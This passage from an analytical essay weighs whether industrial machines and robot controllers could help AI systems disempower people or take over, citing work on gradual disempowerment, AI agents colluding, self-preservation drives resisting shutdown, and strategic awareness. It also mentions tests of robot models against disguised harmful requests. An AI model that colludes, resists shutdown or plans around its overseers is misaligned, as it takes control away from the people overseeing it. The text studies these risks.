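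They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking say in what the economy and the state do. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because automated industries outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment can be temporary, so it does not always amount to takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* scores human influence from 0 to 1 and observes that people could keep formal authority after losing most of their actual influence. A low score describes human influence at one time and does not show how the remaining influence is divided among people.

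Kulveit and colleagues contrast AI with earlier inventions that automated narrow tasks such as weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic. Those inventions left people free to move into more complex work, whereas AI may compete with them at almost every cognitive task. A palletizer or a stretch wrapper automates one narrow task, as a washing machine does. By this reasoning, no number of such machines would disempower people as long as there was plenty of other work that only people could do.

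That would change if general AI had already taken over most office work. Physical jobs would then be among the last that gave firms and governments a reason to keep people content. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while automation spreads, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. If something like this is right, the excavators that replace the last drivers could matter a good deal, even though the first driverless ones are harmless in this respect. The number of machines is therefore a poor measure of the danger, which depends on how much work is left for people.

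### Replies to the argument

Some replies accept the argument and look for remedies. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this a major problem that would remain even if humanity survived the more sudden dangers, and he knows of no good solution. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how institutions might get stuck relying on AI. An institution that sees human deliberation as slow and costly delegates more decisions to AI, its staff lose the skill to make those decisions, and eventually nobody can challenge them. This closely resembles Critch's story of boards cancelling their meetings. Both are reasoning about the future, without a measured case.

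*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax on the use of AI and argues that governments should pass it before they lose the incentive to care about citizens. It cites the rentier states of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, claiming that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly prosperous countries whose citizens have little say in government. They illustrate relative disempowerment much better than destitution. The tax also faces the objection about shifting the burden, since a state funded by it would need its citizens' work even less. Passing the tax early would help only if citizens also secured some lasting power over how the state spent the money.

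*How to Count AIs* (2026) takes a less pessimistic view. It proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, called an A-corp, and considers the objection that A-corps could come to control much of the economy. It answers that the returns from automation will go somewhere in any case, and that the remedies for other kinds of disempowerment are political. This is a fair defence of A-corps, but it does not address the main difficulty. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that politics will still respond to ordinary people by the time they need it to.

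In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the most direct criticism. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, people interpret new technology, organise for or against it, and sometimes change its course. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. He expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives.

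Jedlička is right that a forecast is incomplete if it leaves out organised resistance. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, boycotts and protests, but mainly to explain how AI would weaken them. Jedlička's criticism suggests that people are less likely to lose control unopposed, but it does not show that they would win the conflict, and he does not claim that they would. Timing probably matters a great deal, because drivers who strike while a quarry still needs them can bargain, but ten years after it has automated they can only appeal to the law or to public sympathy.

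Direct evidence is scarce. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines how people use language models in practice and looks for situational disempowerment, as when a model's answers distort someone's view of reality or lead them to judgements that are not really their own. The paper distinguishes this from the more permanent, structural disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It suggests the two could be linked, since teams of people and AI that outperform purely human ones could carry distorted values into important work. But a person who relies too heavily on a chatbot can still vote, earn a wage and stop using the chatbot.

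### Many services and no agent in charge

Narrow systems could also combine in a way that keeps people in control. The engineer Eric Drexler made this case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposes that AI could become very broadly capable as a large collection of services. Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part, with bounded time and resources. Developing new services can itself be a service, so the collection could grow to cover almost any task people wanted done. No single agent would need to pursue its own goals across the whole collection.

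On a building site, one service might survey the ground and another might propose how to dig the foundations. A manager would approve the proposal, an excavator would dig, and each system would stop when it finished its task. Together the systems could do far more than any one of them alone, but none of them would have a reason to resist the manager. Aguirre supports composite systems for much the same reason.

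Drexler's proposal addresses the fear of a single powerful agent better than it addresses the concerns of Critch or of Kulveit and colleagues. A board that stops meeting its automated chief executive could just as easily stop reading its planning service's proposals. Kulveit and colleagues expect society to drift away from human interests even if every AI system follows its instructions, as bounded services would. Bounds do make it easier to change course, however. A service that stops after each task needs a new order before it does anything else, and it would not defend a factory unless someone assigned it that task. This would make the last stage of the production web much harder to reach.

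### Collusion among narrow agents

Drexler's scheme works only if the services do not join forces against the people they serve. Bengio and colleagues explain that AI agents might do so without being programmed to, because cooperation is rational whenever it helps each agent achieve its own goals, even in ways that harm people. Agents with different skills would have the most to offer each other. For example, one that was good at hacking could give another access to a laboratory. Copies of the same agent might cooperate even more readily because they could share the same goals.

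A drive for self-preservation makes this more likely, because it gives otherwise unrelated agents a common interest in preventing shutdown. Bengio and colleagues expect capable agents to develop such a drive even if nobody intends it, since an agent cannot achieve its other goals if people switch it off. Drexler is more optimistic about preventing collusion, at least among systems that answer questions. Developers could use systems with different designs and training, limit what they can tell each other, and have some systems check others' work. These measures seem sensible, but firms would have to keep paying for them under the competitive pressure that Critch describes.

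A palletizer cannot collude in this sense. It would need to prefer some outcomes to others, recognise that people might switch it off and that another system could help prevent this, and have some way to make an arrangement with that system. Its program does none of these things. A thousand palletizers running the same program don't share a goal, because none of them has one. When a palletizer signals to a stretch wrapper that a pallet is ready, the two machines coordinate only as their engineers arranged.

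A learned digging policy is a slightly harder case. It is goal-directed in a weak sense if developers train it with rewards for filling the bucket. But it has no representation of a shutdown or of an ally, so that goal would not lead it to conspire.

Narrow systems can do terrible harm together without colluding. In another of Critch's stories, two rival countries each build a system that detects attacks and automatically retaliates with full force. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. The same happens in a version where people carry out the retaliation, because they have orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. Like a fixed program connected to a nuclear arsenal, these systems could cause a catastrophe but not a takeover.

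The site-wide fleet planner comes closer to meeting the conditions for collusion, because it compares schedules and could exchange offers with a neighbouring site's planner, but it has no model of who can shut it down. If the quarry replaced it with a general AI agent that had one, that agent might collude with similar agents at other firms, even though every excavator it directed would have the same controller.

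## Whether the machines' controllers are becoming general

The assumption that a machine's scope stays fixed is about its software, which is changing quickly for excavators and robot arms. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and companies presented controllers that do several tasks, run on several kinds of machine or follow instructions in ordinary language. People call all of these "general", but a controller can become more general in any of these ways without getting closer to being able to take over.

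### Four kinds of widening

Four different changes tend to go by the same name:

- More tasks on one machine. An excavator that could only dig trenches also learns to load trucks.
- More types of machine. The software that drives an excavator also drives a bulldozer.
- Open-ended instructions. Someone asks in ordinary words for a job that nobody programmed, such as clearing the mud away from a gate, and the system works out how to do it.
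- Planning about people and power. The system predicts what would follow if someone switched it off or put more machines under its command, and it uses those predictions when it chooses what to do.

Strategic awareness, in Carlsmith's sense, means modelling what gaining or keeping power over people would bring about, so a controller has it only if it can plan about people and power. A controller could do fifty earthmoving tasks on ten kinds of machine and still have no data about who can shut it down. Controllers that follow open-ended instructions come closest to strategic awareness, because acting on "finish before the inspector gets here" requires knowing something about inspectors, though that is still far from planning to evade one.

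### An excavator controller that learned four tasks

The ETH Zurich controller with 55 inputs is a useful case because its developers were trying to make it general. Engineers usually build a separate controller for each task and retune it for each new machine or site. Zhai, Terenzi and colleagues (*ExT*, 2025) wanted to replace that practice. Their controller is a transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots, but it has only about 25 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by chatbot standards.

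The controller does four tasks, which together make up a full digging cycle. It fills the bucket, carries the soil to a chosen place and drops it, and moves the empty bucket to the next place to dig. If the bucket hits something immovable, the controller stops digging, frees the bucket and pulls the arm back to a safe position.

The controller's 55 inputs cover the current task and target, the positions and speeds of the joints, the forces in the arm, the bucket's movement and how full it is, the height of the soil and the permitted depth. None of them represents a person, and there is no camera image that could show one. The five outputs are speeds for the turning cab and four arm joints. When the bucket strikes a buried rock, the controller detects only that the arm has stalled, so it would presumably react the same way to a gas pipe.

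Nearly all the training took place in simulation. A separate program that had learned to dig by trial and error supplied 150,000 successful digging runs, equivalent to about 15 days of continuous work. Hand-written planners supplied 150,000 runs each for dumping and for moving the arm, generated in less than two hours on a single graphics processor. For recovery from collisions, a person took over by remote control 2,000 times in the simulator, over about three hours. The transformer learned to imitate all these examples.

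Learning several tasks made the controller better at individual ones. On a real walking excavator, a Menzi Muck M545, the version trained only on dumping missed its target by 8.5 cm on average, while the version trained on all four tasks missed by 3.6 cm. For moving the arm, the average error was 11.4 cm with single-task training and 2.2 cm with training on all four. This gives manufacturers a reason to train a controller on several tasks even if the customer needs only one.

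Zhai and colleagues then had the M545 dig, dump and return six times, using three digging points. On average, a cycle took 36 seconds and moved 0.96 cubic metres of soil, which they describe as comparable to earlier methods. The transformer had learned the movements, but a separate finite state machine determined which task came next. This was a small program, written by people, with a fixed list of stages and rules for moving between them.

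In another test, a version that already knew how to dig and move the arm learned to dump from 1,000 demonstrations, few enough for people to provide by hand. It succeeded in 96% of trials. A version trained from scratch succeeded in 12% of trials after learning from the same 1,000 examples, and in all of them after learning from 150,000. The result suggests that a controller can learn a new task from few demonstrations once it has learned related ones. But dumping is closely related to moving the arm, since both require bringing the bucket to a target, so the experiment doesn't show that 1,000 demonstrations would be enough to teach grading or demolition.

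The controller also adapted to stepped digging limits, unfamiliar soil and a narrower bucket after 600,000 further simulated interactions. A simpler network needed about 115 million to do well and lost much of its original skill. All of these adaptation tests, including the one with 1,000 demonstrations, were in simulation. The real machine performed only tasks for which the controller had already trained extensively.

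ExT therefore widens the range of tasks a controller can do on one machine, and perhaps makes the controller easier to move to other machines. Zhai and colleagues plan to add laser scanning and cameras, which could include people in the controller's data for the first time. Unless its training also changed in other ways, the controller would use data about people only to choose the bucket's next movement.

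### Excavators at work without an operator

The clearest commercial step came from Bedrock Robotics, a San Francisco start-up. Its founders and much of its early team had worked at the driverless-taxi company Waymo. On 17 August, Bedrock Robotics (2026) claimed that excavators with its system were working on customers' sites with nobody in the cab. It named a water treatment plant in Nevada, a large earthwork site in Texas and a project involving 1.2 million cubic yards of soil. The company says it trained its model on tens of thousands of hours in the field and tested the machines for a year under human supervision.

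A site manager still sets the plan. The model then perceives the surroundings, plans the machine's movements and carries them out. Kevin Peterson, the company's chief technology officer, told Oitzman (2026), in *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off*, that the machines were mostly clearing earth and making rough cuts ahead of more detailed work. That is narrower work than "fully autonomous" might suggest. If a machine stops making progress, it will "call home", and people at the company deal with the problem. According to Construction Dive, a trade publication, the machines run autonomously only in approved conditions and stop if they detect a fault.

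They also stop if a person or an unexpected object comes too close, and they don't need barriers around them. The Rundown's *Bedrock’s autonomous excavators target construction’s operator shortage* adds that they restart automatically once the area is clear. In a fenced palletizing cell, someone outside would have to press a reset button first. Manual resets would be hard to manage on an open site with water trucks driving past, but automatic restart relies more on the machine's ability to tell when an area is clear.

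There is little independent confirmation of Bedrock's claims. The customers' praise comes from Bedrock's partners, in Bedrock's own announcement. The Rundown notes that the figures for soil describe whole projects, and that the company has not established how much its machines moved. Although Bedrock markets a kit that can be installed on an existing excavator in a day, the machines working in early September were new ones that it had equipped itself. There is little reason to doubt that the cabs were empty, but nobody outside the company had verified its claims that its productivity was approaching that of human operators and that remote intervention was rare.

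Bedrock intends to extend its software to dump trucks, bulldozers and loaders, and eventually to run fleets that "self-orchestrate". Peterson described a nearer goal, in which an excavator, a bulldozer, a truck and perhaps a grader work as a team. When it announced $270 million in new funding in February, Bedrock Robotics (2026) said the money would help it move from single machines to connected fleets. It raised another $600 million in October, at a valuation of $4.1 billion, according to NDTV Profit. Investors are betting that the software will do much more than rough digging, but the valuation isn't evidence that it can.

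A fleet that planned its own work would be an advanced form of the site-wide fleet planner, and would take over some of the site manager's decisions. Coordinating an excavator with a truck does not require such a system to model who can shut it down. If these plans succeed, the controllers would therefore handle more tasks and more types of machine, but would not necessarily gain strategic awareness.

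Gravis Robotics takes a similar approach but involves operators more. Power Progress reports that its kit has worked with excavators from Develon and Hitachi, and that an operator can load a design file and see the target ground, the boundaries and the buried utilities on a tablet. The company says its controllers keep learning as they dig, so that they can adjust to changing soil. This expands the conditions the controllers can handle more than the kinds of task they can do.

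Caterpillar is widening its range of driverless machines but has not presented one controller for all of them. In January 2026 it announced five product lines, covering excavators, loaders, haul trucks, bulldozers and compactors. The excavators alone are supposed to trench, load and grade, though Waldschmidt notes that the announcement gave limited technical detail. A company video showed all five types working with nobody in the cab, but it is not clear how much software they share.

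Caterpillar first tested autonomous trucks in the 1980s, and by its own count its driverless mining fleet has since travelled more than 385 million kilometres and moved more than 11 billion metric tons of material. After decades of growing autonomy, the trucks still only haul material, which is good evidence that machines can operate with less and less supervision without becoming general.

### Robot foundation models

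A robot foundation model is a large model trained on many robot tasks and then adapted to new tasks or machines. Many of these are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Robot foundation models allow a single controller to perform more tasks, operate more kinds of machine and follow more kinds of instruction.

One of the best documented general controllers is π0.7, from the start-up Physical Intelligence. Ai, Amin and colleagues (*π0.7*, 2026) trained it on successful demonstrations, failed attempts, data from many robots, videos of people and material from the internet. They labelled the robot data with the speed and quality of each attempt so the model could learn from poor examples without copying their faults. The same model made espresso, folded laundry and built cardboard boxes about as well as earlier models that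 the company had tuned separately for each job.

The most relevant test for factory machinery used a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are larger and heavier than the robots Physical Intelligence had used to collect its laundry-folding data. The company had no such data from the UR5e arms, but its model folded shirts with them in 80% of attempts, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The model made about as much progress as very experienced human operators trying the task on those arms for the first time. It gripped the cloth from directly above, whereas people operating the smaller robots had usually tilted the gripper. The range of tasks an arm like this can do depends on its program, and here the program applied a skill learned on other robots.

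It is harder to tell how new the tasks were. Physical Intelligence's best-known example was putting a sweet potato into an air fryer. The model failed without help and succeeded when a person coached it through each step. The training data contained two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, and The Decoder points out that another set of training videos showed an arm opening one and putting a bottle inside. The company admits that, with such a large collection of data, it can hardly be certain what is new. This matters for predicting what the robot will do when nothing similar is in the data, though a factory owner may not care as long as the robot does the job.

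Tests designed by other groups are harder. RoboLab-120 tests robot models on 120 simulated tasks they have not trained on. In *RoboLab* (2026), an earlier Physical Intelligence model, π0.5, completed 13.5% of the complex tasks, though it reached nearly half of the intermediate milestones. Most models succeeded less often as the scene became more crowded. By November, *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reported that its own model completed 37.3% of the whole set, up from 5.4% before it was trained on other simulated tasks. NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy scored 36.8%, π0.5 scored 28.0%, and another NVIDIA model, GR00T N1.6, scored 7.2%.

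Small changes can make a seemingly competent model fail. *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of two older models that succeeded more than 90% of the time on a standard set of tasks. When the testers moved the objects or altered the task, both scored zero. In *MESA* (2026), three Physical Intelligence models completed fewer than 2% of the intermediate steps in a simulator they had not practiced in. These models had learned from real robots, so differences between the simulator and reality may explain part of this failure.

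Google DeepMind's self-reported results on real robots are better but uneven. Its Gemini Robotics 2 model can adapt to a new two-armed robot after a few hours of training, according to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*. With a pair of Franka arms, it succeeded in 74.2% of general pick-and-place attempts and 89.6% of precise insertions. A humanoid robot running the same model succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in.

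The next version followed on 10 November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model. kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5* reports that in a pilot at Mercedes-Benz, humanoid robots took car parts from shared containers and arranged them in trays in the order the assembly line needed, succeeding 96% of the time without human help. This is useful evidence that a broad model can do factory work, but the pilot covered one repetitive job, so it is weak evidence about how the model would do unfamiliar ones.

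Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* grades robot tasks on a five-step scale from early research to production deployment, where a system has proven economic value and meets its field's safety and quality standards. On that scale, the Mercedes-Benz work is a pilot deployment, one step below production. Epoch AI also notes that non-autonomous automation transformed car making and other industries long ago. A robot foundation model therefore has to compete with both people and fixed programs that already work.

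None of these robot tests used an excavator or any other heavy machine. The nearest equivalents are ExT and Bedrock's model, which developers trained specifically for earthmoving.

### A language model above a motion controller

Large language models know a great deal but respond slowly, while a robot arm needs a stream of quick corrections. Ai and colleagues' robots, for example, run at 20 or 50 steps a second. Many designers therefore use two layers, which work roughly as follows:

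1. A person gives a broad instruction, such as "clean the kitchen".
2. The upper layer, usually a model trained on both text and images, looks at the scene and chooses the next step, such as "open the fridge door".
3. The lower layer turns that step and the latest camera images into a short series of movements.
4. The upper layer checks the result and chooses another step, until it judges that the work is finished.

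π0.7 can work this way, with a second model based on the same design choosing the steps. Google DeepMind sells the upper layer separately. Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans a job in stages, can look things up with Google Search, and passes the physical work to a motion model. It can also direct different machines together. In Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, a humanoid and a pair of fixed arms cooperate on one job. Language understanding and fleet orchestration meet in this layer.

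The change is easiest to see in Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged industrial robot. The company's *Tools for your to do list with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes a demonstration in which Spot tidied shoes and soda cans in a house. Engineers would normally have written a state machine that defined each step, but here a version of Google's Gemini Robotics model directed the robot. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 gives robots a sharper brain* reports that Spot uses a later version to read pressure gauges during inspections.

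ExT also relies on a state machine to choose the next task, so someone could replace that state machine with a language model on an excavator too. The language model could use the site plan and the manager's spoken instructions to choose where the controller digs next. The controller would still have 55 inputs and no data about people, but the whole system would be as general as the language model, and would have strategic awareness if the language model did.

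Chu and colleagues used ordinary coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, instead of a specially trained motion model. They gave the agents a task, documentation, a few basic tools and access to the standard software that engineers use to connect a robot's sensors and motors. The agents saved camera images as files, measured distances in them, and wrote their own programs to move the arm. Using Claude Opus 5, the system succeeded in 99.0% of trials on one set of simulated tasks, compared with 82.6% for programs written by human experts. On unfamiliar kitchen tasks with several stages, it succeeded in 28.1%.

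All of this took place in simulation, and speed remains a problem. When a general language model, GPT-6.1-Sol, steered simulated arms directly in *MESA*, its thinking typically took 13 times as long as the movements. Such a system would be too slow to catch a ball. But the upper layer of an excavator's controller would only need to choose the next digging point or revise the day's plan, and a pause of a minute or two hardly matters for those tasks.

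In this arrangement, the manufacturer would install the AI system as part of the product, so the system would not have to break in through the network. The assumption that the machine's scope stays fixed is then no longer separate from the assumption that no general AI will command it.

A language model can explain what a shutdown is and why an agent might resist one, but it meets Carlsmith's condition of strategic awareness only if that knowledge enters its plans. None of the robot tests described here measured whether it does. π0.7 grew out of a small general model that had learned from text and images, and it probably retains traces of that wider knowledge. But its training rewarded it for producing the right movements over the next moment, and knowledge about power has no obvious use in that task. A planner that works on long jobs and supervises other machines has more use for such knowledge.

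A language layer might also make a machine safer. Unlike a trenching controller, a language model could recognise that an order to dig up a hospital's water main is harmful, and companies train their models to refuse such requests. Google tested this with hundreds of disguised requests intended to trick robot systems. According to kv.by, Gemini 4 Argon, which Google used in training the newest robot model, resisted 99.5% of them, against 82% for ER 2. Such refusals protect people from harmful orders given by someone else, but not if the language model is itself the source of the danger.

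The table compares the main systems on the four kinds of widening. "No sign" means that the published descriptions give no indication of the ability, though the system may still have it.

| System | More tasks | More types of machine | Open-ended instructions | Planning about people and power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExT | Yes: four parts of the digging cycle | Slightly: a different bucket, in simulation | No | No: none of its inputs stands for a person |
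| Bedrock's excavators | Some: rough earthwork, with finer work to follow | Planned: trucks, bulldozers and loaders | No sign: a site manager sets the plan | No sign |
| Caterpillar's 2026 machines | Yes: excavators trench, load and grade | Five types, but perhaps not one controller | No sign | No sign |
| π0.7 | Yes: many household and packing jobs | Yes: several kinds of arm | Yes, though new tasks may need coaching | Unlikely in the part that controls movement |
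| ER 2 above a motion model | Yes | Yes: fixed arms and humanoids | Yes | Possible in the upper layer, but untested |

### Do economic pressures favour general controllers?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that AI systems will gain independence because agent AIs will outcompete tool AIs. A tool AI gives people answers or recommendations and leaves them to act, while an agent AI acts itself. Having a person approve each step is slow and expensive, so in his view firms that remove that person will beat those that don't. He also argues that a system that can choose which data to gather, which calculations to run and which experiments to try will learn more than one limited to what people give it. Even a customer who only wanted good advice might therefore get it from an agent.

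The economic half of this argument fits construction well. Bedrock's business is to take the operator out of the cab, and a fleet that organised itself would need less of the site manager's time. The next step would be to have fewer people responding when a machine signals for help. Each step would clearly save money, so the firm has a practical reason to let the software decide a little more.

Gwern's argument explains less about a palletizer, however, because a palletizer already stacks boxes without a person approving each one. The argument is mainly about autonomy, while the assumption of fixed scope is mainly about generality. The part about ability does not show that autonomy leads to generality either. The program that supplied ExT's digging examples was a simple kind of agent, since it learned by trial and error, choosing actions and observing the results. It became very good at digging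 without acquiring any other goals.

The pressure towards general controllers comes from the engineering needed whenever the work changes. A building site needs a lot of it, because the soil, the plan and the neighbouring machines differ from week to week. Zhai and colleagues give this engineering burden as their reason for building ExT. A line that stacks the same carton for ten years needs little. A warehouse that handles thousands of products is somewhere in between, and may pay for an arm that can cope with unfamiliar boxes.

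Companies also have good commercial reasons to keep a palletizer's existing controller. A cheap industrial computer can look up a stacking pattern almost instantly, whereas a model like π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters and needs far more computing power. This argument is weaker against a compact model such as ExT, which is 200 times smaller.

Reliability is the stronger objection. Suppose that a palletizer moves ten boxes a minute, and that a general model handles each one correctly 96% of the time, the rate from the Mercedes-Benz pilot:

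600 boxes an hour × 0.04 = 24 failures an hour

At a 99.9% success rate there would be one failure every 100 minutes, which might be just tolerable in a busy plant. Each failure takes time and may require someone to enter the cell to clear a jam, which is when many of the recorded injuries happened. A model that drops two dozen boxes an hour is a poor choice, even if it can also fold shirts.

Certification also discourages general controllers. An installer can check a fixed program by examining the movements it makes, but nobody can list in advance everything a machine might do in response to open-ended instructions. A properly separate safety circuit removes part of this difficulty, but the installer would still have to consider what new objects and tools the arm might pick up. The European rules on self-evolving safety components give manufacturers another reason to keep learning out of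 the parts that protect people.

The market has room for both specialized and general controllers. Fast Company's *This drum roller doesn't need a driver* describes Crewline, a four-person start-up whose kit automates soil compactors. One of its rollers worked without a driver for 30 days on an airport extension in Texas, and the contractor said that daily downtime fell from six hours to less than one. Crewline works only for earthwork contractors and had 241 companies on its waiting list, which is weaker evidence than sales but suggests that customers will pay for a machine that does one thing well. Applied Intuition, valued at $15 billion, is building a single driving platform for everything from passenger cars to 40-ton mining trucks.

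Gwern's argument is therefore more persuasive about the software that directs machines than about the controllers inside them. A broader program would barely improve a wrapping machine and would do little for most palletizers. It could help excavators and arms that handle varied goods a good deal more, and the easiest way to do this may be to keep a fast, narrow controller and add a general planner to direct it.

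General AI could also affect a palletizer without running on it. The agents in Chu and colleagues' tests wrote ordinary control programs, and a firm could use such an agent to write a stacking program, check it, and install it on the palletizer's existing industrial computer. The machine would be cheap, quick and as narrow as any palletizer today. But the firm would depend on the agent every time the product changed if it no longer employed anyone who could write or read the program.

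## How much physical power the machines would add

Software can spread as fast as networks carry it, but a general AI that needed more physical labour would have to use existing machines or get someone to build new ones. The physical power it could gain from commanding industrial machines therefore depends on how many there are, how quickly factories can make more, and how long they run before someone has to refuel or repair them.

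### The robots in use today

Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed more than 600,000 new robots during the year, up 11%, and China accounted for 59% of those. The 5 million include robot arms that stack boxes, but not stretch wrappers or excavators.

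Robots also leave the stock as they wear out or become obsolete. Inzonex's *State of Industrial Automation & Robotics 2026* (2026) gives a stock of about 4.66 million for 2024. More precise figures for 2025 appear in a Bulgarian news report, Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*, which gives 5.08 million robots in use and nearly 603,000 installed. Together they imply how many robots dropped out of the count:

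4.66 million + 0.60 million − 5.08 million ≈ 0.18 million

Whoever controlled the stock would therefore need roughly 180,000 new robots a year just to keep it level.

Five million robots do only a small part of the world's factory work. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) reports an average of 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one for every 66 employees. Even South Korea, which has the highest density, has about one robot for every nine employees.

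According to Epoch AI, the large majority of industrial robots follow scripted or teleoperated routines. This would limit a general AI less than it limits a factory's own staff, because the AI could write new scripts. But most industrial robot arms are fixed to the floor and can work only on what people or other machines bring to them. An AI system that took control of all 5 million industrial robots overnight could do a great deal of damage, but it could not use them to run a power station or repair a road.

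### How fast factories could make more

In April 2026, Denain and Rivière published *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* for Epoch AI, a research institute. The paper estimates how many robots of each kind the world made in 2025 and how quickly annual production was doubling.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of annual production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
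| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

The estimate for arms is about 5% lower than the Federation's count of installations, probably because Denain and Rivière published before the Federation released its 2025 results. The Federation's earlier forecast for the year was 575,000, according to Inzonex. The two figures also measure slightly different things, since a robot made in December may not be installed until spring.

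The gap is wider for humanoids, for a different reason. Таралеж reports that the Federation counted about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, less than half of the 16,000 produced. Denain and Rivière explain that most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots can't yet do much useful work. They think the six-month doubling time is probably anomalous, both for this reason and because a few thousand units are easier to double than half a million.

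Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand soared. In comparable cases, such as American aircraft production in the Second World War, the annual growth factor of output became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. They conclude that annual production of established kinds of robot might double every 10 to 16 months. For robot arms alone, whose production starts from the slowest growth rate, the same multipliers give a doubling time of roughly 10 to 20 months.

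Factories would be the earliest limit. A new one takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting an American car plant may take only 6 to 10 months. After that, the scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one at each joint. A humanoid of the kind they studied needs six reducers of one type, planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year:

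3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

That is about 30 times current output, but it assumes that nobody else gets any of the gears. Suppliers could expand. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

They assume throughout that human engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers and another 40,000 to 120,000 people to operate the plants. A hostile AI could exploit this growth if the people involved didn't know what they were contributing to, but it would depend on them for several years.

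### How long a machine can work alone

An autonomous excavator can dig without a driver, but not without fuel. Manufacturers' data sheets list the size of the tank, and an operator can estimate fuel use from how hard the engine works. The figures here are illustrative round numbers for a diesel excavator of about 20 tons, not the specification of a particular model. With a 400-litre tank and a consumption of 15 litres an hour:

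400 litres ÷ 15 litres per hour ≈ 27 hours

A 400-litre tank of diesel would run an excavator for about 27 hours at 15 litres an hour, 40 hours of light work at 10, or 20 hours of hard digging at 20. At the ETH Zurich excavator's rate of 0.96 cubic metres every 36 seconds, 27 hours of digging would make a hole slightly larger than an Olympic swimming pool before someone had to bring more diesel.

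A thousand such excavators working around the clock would burn 360,000 litres of fuel a day, enough to fill about ten large road tankers. People have to drive the tankers and run the refinery and the pipeline. Electric excavators would need chargers and a working power grid instead.

The machines need fuel most often, but they also need transport, maintenance and repair. Moving an excavator to another site takes a heavy lorry and someone to chain the machine down. Joints need grease, and filters and engine oil typically need changing after a few hundred hours of work. Bucket teeth wear down, hydraulic hoses burst, and tracks come off. Each repair requires a mechanic who can reach the machine and a spare part that some factory still makes. When Bedrock Robotics' excavators get stuck, they also need help from people at the company.

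Robots could in principle take over each of these jobs. A driverless tanker could bring the diesel, and a robot arm could connect the hose. But the tanker would also need fuel, tyres and repairs, so the machines would still depend on people elsewhere in the supply chain unless machines did all of that work too.

A bolted-down palletizer draws its power from the mains and never has to move, yet it might stop sooner. Suppose that it stacks ten boxes a minute, that a full pallet holds 60 boxes, and that its magazine holds 15 empty pallets:

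60 boxes ÷ 10 boxes per minute = 6 minutes per pallet

15 pallets × 6 minutes = 90 minutes

Someone has to refill the magazine after an hour and a half, and the line will back up sooner if nobody removes the full pallets. The arm also needs boxes to stack, compressed air or a vacuum pump for its gripper, a new stacking pattern when the product changes, and someone to clear jams and replace worn suction cups.

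Other machines can do some of this. The International Federation of Robotics reports that 117,000 transport and logistics robots shipped in 2025, and a driverless forklift could supply the pallets. In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee expects specialised robots and people to keep working together. A robot bolted to the floor is cheaper, more durable and easier to repair than a humanoid, and it can do most of a task if a person brings it the parts. Firms might automate 95% to 99% of the job and hire someone for the rest.

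### The industrial explosion

This human work would matter much less if machines could build, fuel and repair one another. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, describes how that might happen once AI systems can do people's cognitive work. Forethought calls it a rough research note and expresses limited confidence in its methods and conclusions.

In its first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI systems direct them. Workers might wear cameras and microphones and receive instructions for each step, while the AI systems reorganise whole factories. Forethought estimates a one-off gain of about ten times in physical output, by multiplying three factors:

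2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or about 10

The factor for workers comes from studies in which the best workers in a firm produced 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The factor for firms comes from the gap between top firms and average ones. The last factor assumes that many office workers move into manual jobs because AI has taken over their old ones.

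Multiplying the two factors probably gives too high an estimate. Top firms may be productive partly because they already employ better workers, in which case some of the gain would be counted twice. They may also own better machines, which instructions through an earpiece can't supply. The estimate also assumes that millions of people would accept being directed this way.

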